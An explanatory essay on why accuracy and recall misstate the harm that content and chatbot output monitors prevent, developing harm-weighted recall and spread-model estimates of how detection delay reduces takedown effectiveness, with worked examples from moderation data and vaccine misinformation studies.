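# Why classifier accuracy misstates the harm that output monitors prevent when content spreads

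## What an output monitor does and what accuracy measures

An output monitor is a system that checks what people or AI systems produce and can block, remove or flag what it judges harmful. Examples include software that looks for nudity on a social network and a small model that reads a chatbot's reply and cuts it off partway. Developers and regulators usually score these systems as classifiers. They label a set of items as harmful or harmless, run the monitor on the set and count how often it agrees with the labels. Each item counts equally in that score, but some items cause far more harm than others, especially where content spreads from person to person. A monitor can therefore have an excellent score and prevent very little harm, or have a poor score and prevent a lot.

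### When a monitor can act

Some monitors are output filters, which hold each item back until it passes a check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards) describes such a filter in ChatGPT's image generator. A model trained to reason about content rules inspects each finished picture before the user sees it and blocks the picture if it breaks them. Nobody has seen an item when such a filter catches it. The check adds a delay, which matters little for a picture that already takes a while to generate.

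Timing matters more for text. Chatbots produce text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and most chat products show the tokens as they arrive. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe the two poor options this leaves an operator whose monitor judges only complete replies. The operator can show a reply at once and withdraw it after the user has read it, or make every user wait. Their own monitor scores each token as the reply is being written and ends the reply when the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. On their test data, it did about as well as monitors that read whole replies, after seeing on average only the first 18% of the tokens.

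Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built a monitor of the same kind in *HaloGuard 2.0*. After each token, it estimates the probability that the reply so far is unsafe, and it stops the reply if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold is meant for very short harmful answers, and the lower one for replies that drift into harm. Lenin and colleagues point out that monitoring a reply as it is written can lead to two timing errors. The monitor may stop a reply that would have continued harmlessly, or it may stop one only after the user has seen the harmful part. The second error is also a risk for the monitor in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which reads the text at only a few checkpoints.

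Other monitors act after publication. Social networks let most posts appear immediately and review some of them later, when software or a user flags them. The platform can then remove a post, demote it, restrict it by age or label it. Similarly, AI companies use deployment monitors to review an AI system's outputs or actions in live use, often after release. OpenAI, for instance, uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse of its image generator, and suspends some accounts where it finds a continuing pattern. By then the early images have already been released, and the monitor can prevent only the images the account would have made next.

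### The standard measures

Wherever it acts, a monitor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the monitor flags, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it flags by mistake. A true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it lets through. A false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it lets through, in other words a miss. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

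- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all items that the monitor judged correctly.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that it caught.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really were harmful.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it flagged.

Most monitors give each item a score and act on items above a threshold the operator chooses. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases misses, so precision rises and recall falls. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tie precision and recall to two legal rights. A false positive takes down lawful speech, and a false negative can leave illegal hate speech in place. They argue that a single summary number hides whether a platform favors precision or recall.

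Accuracy is the most familiar measure, but also the most misleading when harm is rare. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. This is a realistic order of magnitude, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. The table compares three imaginary monitors on a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful.

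| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99.90% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Catches 900 harmful items, wrongly flags 9,990 | 98.99% | 90% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Catches 900 harmful items, wrongly flags 100 | 99.98% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The monitor that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, because it is right about all 999,000 harmless items and wrong only about the 1,000 harmful ones. It is more accurate than the second monitor, which finds 90% of the harm, and within 0.08 percentage points of the third, which most operators would be very happy to have. Precision and recall clearly distinguish the three.

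The same thing happens with real data. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter found a third of the toxic comments, and 58% of what it removed was toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but removing no comments would have scored 94.1%.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, now requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports to follow a common EU template, for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 for users' content and a recall of 0.0015, which taken literally means that its automated systems caught 3 of every 2,000 violating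 items.

That last figure may reflect how it was calculated as much as how well the classifiers work. The European Commission set the template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". This is an odd base for recall, which depends on what the system failed to remove. The platforms also calculated all these figures themselves. Still, a reader could not have inferred either recall figure from the accuracy reported next to it.

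Specialists therefore tend not to report accuracy. In its online machine learning course, Google advises developers to avoid it when one class is much rarer than the other. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a free tool for detecting harmful text and images. It gives the tool a score for each category of harm, based on the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1. The tool's scores on text range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

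Estimating recall takes a lot of work because people have to look for the misses among everything the monitor let through. Recall also means little when a test set holds only one or two harmful items, as Google notes. A large enough sample solves both of these measurement problems, but recall still gives a post that nobody opened the same weight as one that millions of people saw.

### From items to exposure

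A view, or impression, is one showing of an item to one person. Engagement is anything a viewer does in response, such as liking, commenting or sharing. In a reshare, a viewer passes the item on to their own audience. A cascade is the tree of reshares and further posts that starts from one original item.

Researchers usually have to reconstruct the tree because a platform's data may show who reshared a post but not where they came across it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts, links each reposter to the account they follow that had shared the post most recently. Discussion threads also form trees, with the first post as the root and the replies as branches (*Go viral or go broadcast?*, 2020).

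Suppose a small network has 10,000 posts, ten of them harmful. Without intervention, those ten would get 100,000 views in total. One would get 99,000, and the other nine would share the remaining 1,000.

Monitor A removes the nine small posts before anyone sees them but misses the big one. Monitor B removes only the big post, also before anyone sees it. Neither raises any false alarms, so both have 100% precision. A has 90% recall and 99.99% accuracy but prevents only 1% of the exposure. B has 10% recall and 99.91% accuracy, barely better than doing nothing, but prevents 99% of the exposure. Because A scores higher on accuracy and recall and ties with B on precision and false positive rate, anyone choosing between them on these standard measures would pick A, even though B prevents far more exposure.

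The example's numbers are invented and its split is extreme, but views of real content are also uneven. Facebook's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that a small amount of content can go viral very quickly while other content stays online for years unseen. The company argued that a measure of enforcement should take views into account because content does its harm when people see it. The European Commission similarly requires platforms to report a measure of exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content and, where applicable, an estimate of the average views such content gets before they act. The quantitative template has dedicated cells for the accuracy figures, while the exposure figures go into a free-text field of at most 5,000 characters.

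The example also assumes that every view does the same harm, which is false for some harms. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, recommends counting impressions for things like spam and offensive material, which do harm by reaching large numbers of people. It calls impressions a poor measure for human trafficking, where the perpetrators try to stay out of sight. The ideal measure would be the harm-prevented share, which is the harm a monitor averts divided by the harm that would have occurred without it, and views are a good stand-in for harm only in some cases.

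Uneven spread is the only cause of the gap in the ten-post example, because both monitors acted before the first view. Real monitors are often late. Two of the four reasons Facebook lists for why people see harmful content are that they see it before anyone detects it or while it waits for review. In both cases the post ends up as a true positive, so recall is the same as if the monitor had caught it before anyone saw it. *HaloGuard 2.0* likewise counts an unsafe reply as caught if the stopping rule fires at any point in its tests, so a stop on the last word counts as much as a stop on the first.

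Removing a post also prevents less harm than its view count would suggest if someone uploads a saved copy or the author writes a replacement.

Classification scores often overstate how well a monitor works, but they understate it for Monitor B, and spread can add to this effect. Taking down a post while its cascade is still small may also prevent reshares and copies. Those posts are never made, so they are not counted as true positives. Counting views instead of items does not automatically fix this. TSPA warns that catching a post before it reaches a wide audience can look less impressive than catching it afterwards. If a platform measures its impact by adding up the views on the posts it has removed, a post removed after 50,000 views adds a thousand times as much to the total as the same post removed after 50.

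## Defining the harm a monitor prevents

To measure the harm a monitor prevented, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the monitor. The evaluator must choose a baseline and decide what counts as harm, preferably before looking at any results. The views a post collected before removal measure harm that the monitor was too late to stop.

### The baseline

A platform that switched off one classifier would still take down some of the same posts later, through user reports and human review. The baseline for deciding whether the classifier is worth running should include those other safeguards. Measuring what moderation achieves as a whole requires a baseline with none of them.

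The baseline also needs to specify whether it includes exposure outside the platform. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) starts from a recommender that never suggests harmful content, and assumes that users can still find such content elsewhere. An evaluation that only measures views on the platform counts every blocked view as harm prevented, even if the user then watches the same video on another site.

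Nobody can observe the baseline directly, and experiments recover only part of it. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, point out that tests at scale are costly and that outside events make the results of a full rollout hard to interpret. Experiments on individual users also miss effects on the network as a whole. They instead use a simulation in which one stage determines what each user sees and another determines whether the user retweets it. They fitted both stages to five years of Italian public debate on Twitter. The model described each month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, except in March 2020, when COVID-19 broke out in Italy.

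Pisani and colleagues simulated changes such as a chronological feed. An evaluator could in principle simulate a platform without its monitor in the same way. But the model takes the number of posts from each politician and news outlet as given, so it could not show authors replacing posts the monitor removed.

### The formula

For each harmful item, let H be the harm it would do without the monitor. Let d be 1 if the monitor catches the item and 0 if it does not. Let s be the remaining share, the part of the item's harm that has not yet happened when the monitor acts. Summing over all harmful items (Σ) gives:

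Harm-prevented share = Σ(d × s × H) / ΣH

Multiplying and dividing by Σ(d × H) splits this into two factors:

Harm-prevented share = [Σ(d × H) / ΣH] × [Σ(d × s × H) / Σ(d × H)]

The first factor is harm-weighted recall, which counts each item in proportion to the harm it would have done. The second is the average remaining share of the caught items, also weighted by harm. A monitor can score low on the first by missing the most harmful items, and on the second by catching harmful items late.

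Harm-weighted recall also has a simple relation to ordinary recall. The mean of d × H equals mean(d) × mean(H) + Cov(d, H), where the covariance is positive if the monitor tends to catch the more harmful items and negative if it tends to miss them. Since mean(d) is recall, dividing by mean(H) gives:

Harm-weighted recall = recall + Cov(d, H) / mean(H)

Suppose a platform has 1,000 harmful items and harm is proportional to views. Without a monitor, 990 of the items would get 100 views each and the other 10 would get 100,000 each, for a total of 1,099,000 views. Monitor Y catches 940 of the low-view items and 5 of the high-view ones. Monitor Z catches 490 low-view items and all 10 high-view ones. Both monitors act on the items they catch when 30% of each item's harm is still to come.

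| | Monitor Y | Monitor Z |
|---|---|---|
| Items caught | 945 | 500 |
| Recall | 94.5% | 50% |
| Views those items would have had | 594,000 | 1,049,000 |
| Harm-weighted recall | 54% | 95% |
| Harm-prevented share | 16% | 29% |

Y's recall is almost twice Z's, but Y prevents only slightly more than half as much harm. The covariance term subtracts 40 percentage points from Y's recall and adds 45 to Z's. Y would match Z if it acted sooner, while 53% of the harm was still to come. But even if Y acted before the first view, it could prevent at most 54% of the harm.

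The remaining share has to be weighted by harm too. Suppose Y caught small items with 90% of their harm still to come and large ones with only 10%. The unweighted average remaining share would be about 90%, and multiplying that by 54% would give nearly half as the share of harm prevented. The true share would be 12%, because most of the harm is in the five large items that Y caught late.

Real evaluations have to estimate most of these quantities, starting with recall. Wei and colleagues note that dividing takedowns by the estimated number of violations gives recall. That estimate is the number of posts times prevalence, so prevalence must be a share of posts. Facebook publishes it as a share of views, and mixing the two produces a meaningless figure.

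*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) derives an upper limit on recall from records that platforms already hold. If a platform has correctly removed T items and has confirmed user reports of C others that it left up, recall is at most T / (T + C). The limit holds only if T includes removals by every route, since leaving some out makes recall look lower than it is.

The same reasoning applies when we measure harm instead of counting items. Suppose a platform removes 900 items that would have had 100 views each, and users report 100 more that reached 10,000 views each. Recall is then at most 90%, and harm-weighted recall is at most about 8%.

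### When recall is enough

Recall is an unbiased measure of the share of harm prevented if the monitor acts before release, its misses are unrelated to how much harm an item would do, and blocked items do not return as copies or substitutes. Under these conditions, every s is 1 and the covariance is zero, so the formula reduces to recall.

A filter on a private chatbot can come close to this. Each reply reaches only one user unless that user publishes it. If the replies are also similar in severity, the developer has good reason to report recall, which requires no forecast of harm. But even an unbiased estimate can be far off when a few items account for most of the harm.

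Social networks deliberately violate the second condition. Meta ranks posts for human review by their severity, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a score from Meta's researchers called integrity value, which is (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. Reviewers next see the post whose estimated integrity value is changing fastest. If the predictions are at all accurate, this raises the covariance, and recall understates the harm that reviewers prevent.

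Popular posts can also be easier to recognize. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives the example of a post that has 15 comments expressing disbelief or linking to a fact-check after 1,000 impressions, and is therefore more likely to be a hoax. But the monitor gets this evidence only after people have seen the post. Waiting for it raises harm-weighted recall but lowers the remaining share, so waiting prevents more harm only if the product of the two increases.

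### Choosing a harm function

The example counted every view as equally harmful. In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, Schultz (2018), writing as Facebook's head of data analytics, similarly defined total impact as the number of views times the impact per view. He argued that time online is not the best measure, because hate speech with a million views in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech with 10 views in 30 minutes. Counting views works well for a hoax, since each new reader is one more person it might mislead.

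An intimate image published without consent does much of its harm at the first view, especially if the viewer knows the victim. Later views add to the harm, but removing the image cannot undo the harm from the first. The harm function therefore has a large fixed part and a smaller part that grows with views.

Incitement may do little until it reaches enough people to form a crowd. If that takes 50,000 views, cutting a post's audience from 100,000 to 60,000 prevents no harm, while cutting it to 40,000 prevents all of it. Several posts with the same message might also cross the threshold together, and then no single post has its own harm to enter in the formula. But a threshold in views is only an assumption. *HarmPot* (2024), a scheme for labeling posts by their potential to cause offline violence, is based instead on who the post addresses, when, how and why.

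Dangerous technical instructions can cause harm if even one reader is able and willing to use them. If each viewer has probability p of being such a reader, the chance of at least one among v viewers is 1 − (1 − p)^v. With p at one in a million, the chance is 0.01% after 100 views and 10% after 100,000, so harm is nearly proportional to views. With p at one in a hundred, as might be true on a specialist forum, the chance is 63% after 100 views and close to 100% after 1,000, so an item with 100,000 views is hardly worse than one with 1,000.

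The next table applies each function to monitors Y and Z. Each caught item now stops spreading after 70% of the views it would otherwise have had. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the intimate image does all its harm at the first view.

| When the harm occurs | Harm-weighted recall (Y / Z) | Harm-prevented share (Y / Z) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to views | 54% / 95% | 16% / 29% |
| All at the first view | 94.5% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
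| All on passing 50,000 views | 50% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| When one capable reader sees it (p = 1 in 100) | 94% / 50% | 19% / 10% |

Z is the better monitor for hoaxes, and Y is better for dangerous instructions on the specialist forum. Neither prevents any harm from intimate images or incitement, because both act after that harm has occurred. The share of harm that remains when a monitor acts depends on the harm function as well as on the monitor's speed. With 30% of views still to come, 30% of a hoax's harm remains, compared with about 20% for a small item of dangerous instructions and almost none for a large one.

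An evaluator who is unsure of the harm function should calculate how much harm each monitor prevents under every plausible function. If the same monitor prevents the most harm under all of them, the uncertainty does not affect which monitor to choose.

### Severity weights

A harm function compares items of the same kind. To add up different kinds of harm, an evaluator also needs severity weights, which set, for example, how many views of spam are as bad as one view of a violent threat. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of a million views of spam but only 20% of a thousand views of threats. If all views count equally, it prevents 90% of the harm. If a view of a threat counts as much as 1,000 views of spam, the figure is 55%, and if it counts as much as 100,000, the figure is 21%.

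Measurement cannot determine which weight is right. Schultz wrote that Facebook could not numerically compare the impact of, for example, terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. The company instead sorted harms into priorities, which he acknowledged was partly subjective. These categories also do not always match what a classifier detects. A nude picture breaks Facebook's rules whoever posts it, but Schultz said reviewers would give it higher priority if a man had posted it to take revenge on a former partner.

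*Objectionable Online Content* (2021) treats severity as a continuous scale and says the only agreement is that criminal content is severe. It adds that presentation matters, since a film that glamorizes violence may do more harm than one that shows its consequences. It recommends postponing severity labels until systems can detect whether objectionable content is present.

Anyone who can choose the weights after seeing the results can make almost any monitor look good. The people responsible for the policy, such as a regulator or a platform's policy staff, should therefore set the weights, not the team that built the monitor. They should hear from those who suffer the harm, then fix and publish the weights before the evaluation starts. Publishing the results for each category as well lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

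Using such weights to direct reviewers involves a tradeoff. *QUEST* (2021) simulates review queues for content moderation, starting from a queue that ranks posts only by predicted views. As the simulated platform gave certain topics more weight, reviewers covered more of those topics but less content overall. A weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain for the favored topics with only a modest overall loss.

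### Vaccine posts on Facebook

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand quantified a harm function, estimating how much links about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. They defined a link's impact as its exposure (how many people saw it) combined with its persuasive effect (how much seeing it changed their intention to get vaccinated).

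VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two survey experiments behind the persuasion estimates. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. The misinformation reduced vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second experiment used 90 widely shared articles and 10,122 participants, and other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and familiarity. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the headline was true made no significant difference.

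*Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (MIT Sloan, 2024) describes how researchers used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links from the first three months of 2021, then combined the predictions with Facebook's data on views. The links had 2.7 billion views in total, and those that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation had only 0.3% of them.

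CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that links flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-skeptical links lowered them by 2.28 points. Unflagged links therefore caused about 98% of the estimated harm, although a flagged link did more harm per view. A single *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

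If a flag counts as a catch, the fact-checking system had a harm-weighted recall of about 2%. That is probably too low, because recall depends on the harm the flagged links would have done without the flags, and the 0.05 points include only the harm they did after Facebook showed them to fewer people. But even if Facebook had cut their views by nine-tenths, the flagged links would have accounted for only about 18% of the harm in the baseline.

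The *Tribune* story was factual, so even a classifier that caught every false claim would have let it through. Whether the story belongs in the formula depends on what the evaluator counts as harmful. In the Pulitzer Center's *A Field’s Dilemmas* (2024), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan objects to calling it misinformation. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) warns that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and that hiding them could increase distrust of the media and institutions.

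Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes the researchers calling the balance between free expression and misinformation "an extremely challenging normative question." In *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, Allen told Walsh that society might decide to accept the lost vaccinations for the sake of free expression, but that it previously had no estimate of how many there were.

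The estimate of that loss is the weakest part of the study. The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content, which Allen called a back-of-the-envelope figure. Lowering the intentions of 233 million users by 2.3 points amounts to about 5.4 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of the changed intentions became changed behavior, but the experiments measured only intentions. This is common in the field. The Pulitzer Center article cites a review of 759 misinformation studies, fewer than 1% of which looked at what participants later did.

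Survey participants read a headline because they are asked to, while Facebook users may scroll past it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experts how well results from the paper's survey experiments on political persuasion would carry over to online video ads. The median expert expected 14% of the effect to carry over, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Effects also fade over time. In one of the experiments, support for a policy rose by about 13 percentage points at first but was only about 5 points higher a month later.

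These discounts come from ads about immigration and may not apply to headlines about vaccines. If the median discount did apply, the 3 million would shrink to about 420,000. The 46-fold ratio would stay the same, because a discount that applies equally to flagged and unflagged links cancels out, so the ratio is more reliable than the total. If flagged links mostly reached people who had already decided against the vaccine, the ratio would change, and flagged links would matter even less. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* suggests that such audiences are common for problematic content.

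Another objection is that the researchers tested 130 headlines and predicted the effects of the other 13,000 or so links. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) notes this extrapolation and instead fits an epidemic model to vaccination records and antivaccine tweets from US counties. It also finds that exposure increases vaccine hesitancy. This supports the direction of the effect, but nobody randomized who saw the tweets, and the study does not test the 46-fold ratio. The Facebook data also left out videos, photos and text posts without links. Including them could raise the total and move the ratio either way.

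Finally, the study used average effects, which suit vaccination because many small changes in intention can add up to many missed shots. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation's average effect on intentions is small. But the average is a poor measure of some harms. Nyhan's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about children held captive in a Washington pizzeria. Millions of people came across it, and one of them went there and fired a rifle. A survey experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly not have included him.

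## Estimating what is lost to delay

An evaluator has to use posts that stayed up to estimate what share of a removed post's cascade was still to come. One way is to fit a spread model, which combines how many further posts each post causes with how soon it causes them. The model gives the remaining share for any detection delay.

### A model of posts that cause other posts

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, used a Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely for a while. Researchers use the same mathematics for other things that come in clusters, such as bankruptcies in *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) and seizures in *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026). Here the events are posts on a topic. Some appear spontaneously at a background rate μ, and the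 rest are reactions to earlier posts. The expected rate of new posts at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

The sum runs over all earlier posts, and tᵢ is the time of post i. The function φ, known as the kernel, is the rate at which a post of a given age causes new ones. In the full model this rate also depends on how many followers the author has. Averaged over authors, it is a power law:

φ(t) = n × θ × c^θ / (t + c)^(1 + θ)

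- n is the branching factor, the average number of further posts that one post directly causes over its whole life.
- c is a short waiting time before people react. Schneider and Rizoiu set it to 30 seconds.
- θ controls how quickly people forget the post. A higher θ means faster forgetting.

A power law drops steeply at first and then very slowly, so an old post still draws an occasional reaction. The half-life in this model is the time by which half of a post's direct reactions have occurred, which equals c(2^(1/θ) − 1).

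If n is below 1, the average cascade contains 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) posts, including the one that started it. With n = 0.75, that is four posts.

Now suppose a monitor removes a harmful post at age D. By then the post has directly caused, on average,

n_D = n(1 − (c/(c + D))^θ)

further harmful posts. If the monitor also removes each of those at age D, and each of theirs, the average cascade shrinks to 1/(1 − n_D) posts. Comparing the two cascade sizes gives the harm reduction:

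Harm reduction = (n − n_D) / (1 − n_D)

In the formula for the harm-prevented share, each item is now a whole cascade, and its harm is the number of posts in it. When the monitor catches a cascade, the harm reduction is the share of its posts that have not yet been made.

### Removal after 24 hours

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. They collected 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. The median estimates were n = 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes for #climatescam, and n = 0.44 and a half-life of 13.97 minutes for #americafirst. With these values, removal after 24 hours reduces harm by 29% for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst.

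They chose 24 hours as the deadline under EU rules. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Digital Services Act itself only requires platforms to act "expeditiously." The 24-hour limits for obviously illegal content came from national laws such as Germany's.

The #climatescam figure follows from a half-life of 7.48 minutes and c = 0.5 minutes, which give 2^(1/θ) = 15.96, so θ ≈ 0.25. After 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, the share of direct reactions still to come is (0.5/1,440.5)^0.25, or about 13.6%. The post has therefore caused n_D = 0.75 × 0.864 = 0.648 others. Harm reduction is (0.75 − 0.648)/(1 − 0.648), or 29%.

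The same steps give 47% for removal after one hour and 58% after 10 minutes. Most of the loss occurs early. The figure falls by 17 percentage points in the first 10 minutes and by another 29 over the rest of the first 24 hours.

Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that removal within a day can work even on a platform as fast as Twitter, and that it works best on the most viral content. They suggest directing human flaggers to content with n above 0.8, where they expect removal to prevent more than half of the harm.

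### How far to trust the percentages

At zero delay, n_D is zero and harm reduction equals n. A monitor that removes every #climatescam post the instant it appears would score 75%, because the formula treats the first post as unavoidable harm. This makes sense for a monitor that acts after publication but is wrong for an output filter, which also stops the first post.

This ceiling explains part of the reported advantage for viral content. With the half-life held at 7.48 minutes, raising n from 0.44 to 0.75 roughly triples harm reduction at 24 hours, from 10% to 29%. Excluding the first post, the share of posts prevented rises from 22% to 39%.

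The rest of the rise comes from assuming that the monitor removes every harmful descendant at the same age as the first post. A more viral cascade has more descendants for the monitor to remove. If the monitor instead removes only the first post, and does so after 24 hours, it prevents 13.6% of the later posts whatever n is. The table shows how much this assumption matters for #climatescam.

| Delay | Direct reactions still to come | Harm reduction, removing every harmful post at this age | Same, leaving out the first post | Harm reduction, removing only the first post |
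|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 47% | 58% | 78% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 47% | 63% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 29% | 39% | 10% |

The column that applies depends on how the content spreads. If people reply with new posts, the monitor has to find each one, and some will take longer to find than others. If people only reshare the original and the platform deletes the reshares along with it, even the same-delay assumption overstates the loss, because a reshare made a minute before the removal is up for only a minute.

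The model also treats every reaction to a harmful post as harmful. Schneider and Rizoiu acknowledge that some reactions are harmless, but they estimated n from all posts with a hashtag, without labeling any as harmful. If only half of the reactions were harmful, the relevant n for #climatescam would be 0.375, and removal at 24 hours would reduce harm by about 8%.

The slow tail of the power law matters just as much. With the #climatescam values, about 10% of a post's direct reactions come after three days and 6% after a month. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the view counts of tweets over their first three days. Between the first day and the third, 30% of tweets got no new views and another 36% gained at most 10%. The fitted kernel is compatible with this, as it adds only 4% to direct reactions over those two days. But if reactions stopped completely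 after three days, removal at 24 hours would reduce harm by 7% instead of 29%, and removal at 10 minutes would reduce it by 45% instead of 58%.

Other spread models give much higher figures. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modeled 454 bursts of misinformation about the 2020 US election, containing 10.5 million tweets. In their model, each post adds to a topic's virality based on its author's follower count, and the virality decays over time. The simulated platform stops all posts on the topic some time after the burst begins. Truong and colleagues instead simulated about 10,000 accounts that post and reshare on a network built from Twitter data, where each illegal post disappears from every feed after a random delay.

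| Delay | Schneider and Rizoiu, #climatescam | Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 52% | 94% | – |
| 4 hours | 39% | 56% | 95–100% |
| 24 hours | 29% | – | about 60% |

These percentages measure different things. Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply one delay to a whole topic, so a post that appears after the cutoff gets no time online. With a separate 30-minute delay for every post, far more would get through. They also warn that the effect shrinks dramatically if the platform acts on only a fifth of the bursts. The delays in the last column are averages. When the average is a day, a third of the posts in the simulation are removed within 10 hours. The figure of about 60% applies to both views of illegal content and the number of people who see any. The actual delays that Truong and colleagues found in an EU database ranged from days to months.

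Corrections on X allow a more direct estimate. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compares posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Notes cut reposts by 46.1% after they appeared, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that about 25% of reposts were still to come when the note appeared. For views, the reductions were 13.5% and 5.5%, so about 41% were still to come. These posts would have averaged 2.9 million views without notes, so the estimates may not apply to ordinary posts.

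An evaluator can trust the models for the direction of the effect and the rough shape of the curve, but needs data from a particular platform to estimate a percentage for it.

### A fast monitor against an accurate one

Consider two monitors for #climatescam posts. The slow one has 95% recall and acts after 24 hours, and the fast one has 70% recall and acts after 10 minutes. Suppose that a cascade the monitor misses runs in full, and that misses are unrelated to the size of the cascade. The harm-prevented share is then recall times harm reduction:

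- Slow monitor: 0.95 × 29% = 28%
- Fast monitor: 0.70 × 58% = 41%

The fast monitor prevents almost 50% more harm than the slow one, even though it misses six times as many cascades. Its recall could fall to 47% before the two prevented equal harm. Perfect recall would not help the slow monitor much, since it would still prevent only 29% of the harm. To match the fast monitor, it would have to act within about two hours.

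In practice, a monitor that misses a post may still catch the reactions to it. If each monitor judges every post in the cascade independently, the slow monitor still prevents 28%, but the fast one prevents 50%. Cutting off the kernel at three days also favors the fast monitor, which then prevents 32% while the slow one prevents 7%.

The ranking can reverse when content spreads more slowly. If direct reactions had a half-life of 20 hours and everything else stayed the same, the slow monitor would prevent 57% of the harm and the fast one 49%. An operator choosing between speed and recall therefore needs to know how quickly the content spreads.

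This comparison leaves out false positives, which may be more common when a monitor works quickly. Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases, and suggest that platforms reduce the visibility of doubtful posts while reviewing them. In a spread model by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, reducing a topic's virality by 10% four hours into a burst cut the total number of posts by 45%, while complete removal at the same time cut it by 56%. The 45% figure assumes that the platform acts on every burst. An operator could use a fast monitor to slow the spread and a more accurate one to decide what to remove.

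### When one post causes several more

Schneider and Rizoiu assume that n is below 1, since retweet cascades eventually die out. If n is 1 or more, the expected size of a cascade is infinite. Real cascades are finite because people lose interest and the audience runs out, but n can exceed 1 while a post is taking off.

Suppose that a monitor catches a share q of harmful posts before anyone reshares them. Each post then causes n(1 − q) others on average. Spread is certain to die out if this number is below 1, which requires

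q > 1 − 1/n

Epidemiologists use the same formula for the share of a population that must be immune to stop an infectious disease. For n = 3 the threshold is 67%.

| Share caught before resharing | Further posts per post | Average cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | Grows by 20% per generation |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 posts |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 posts |

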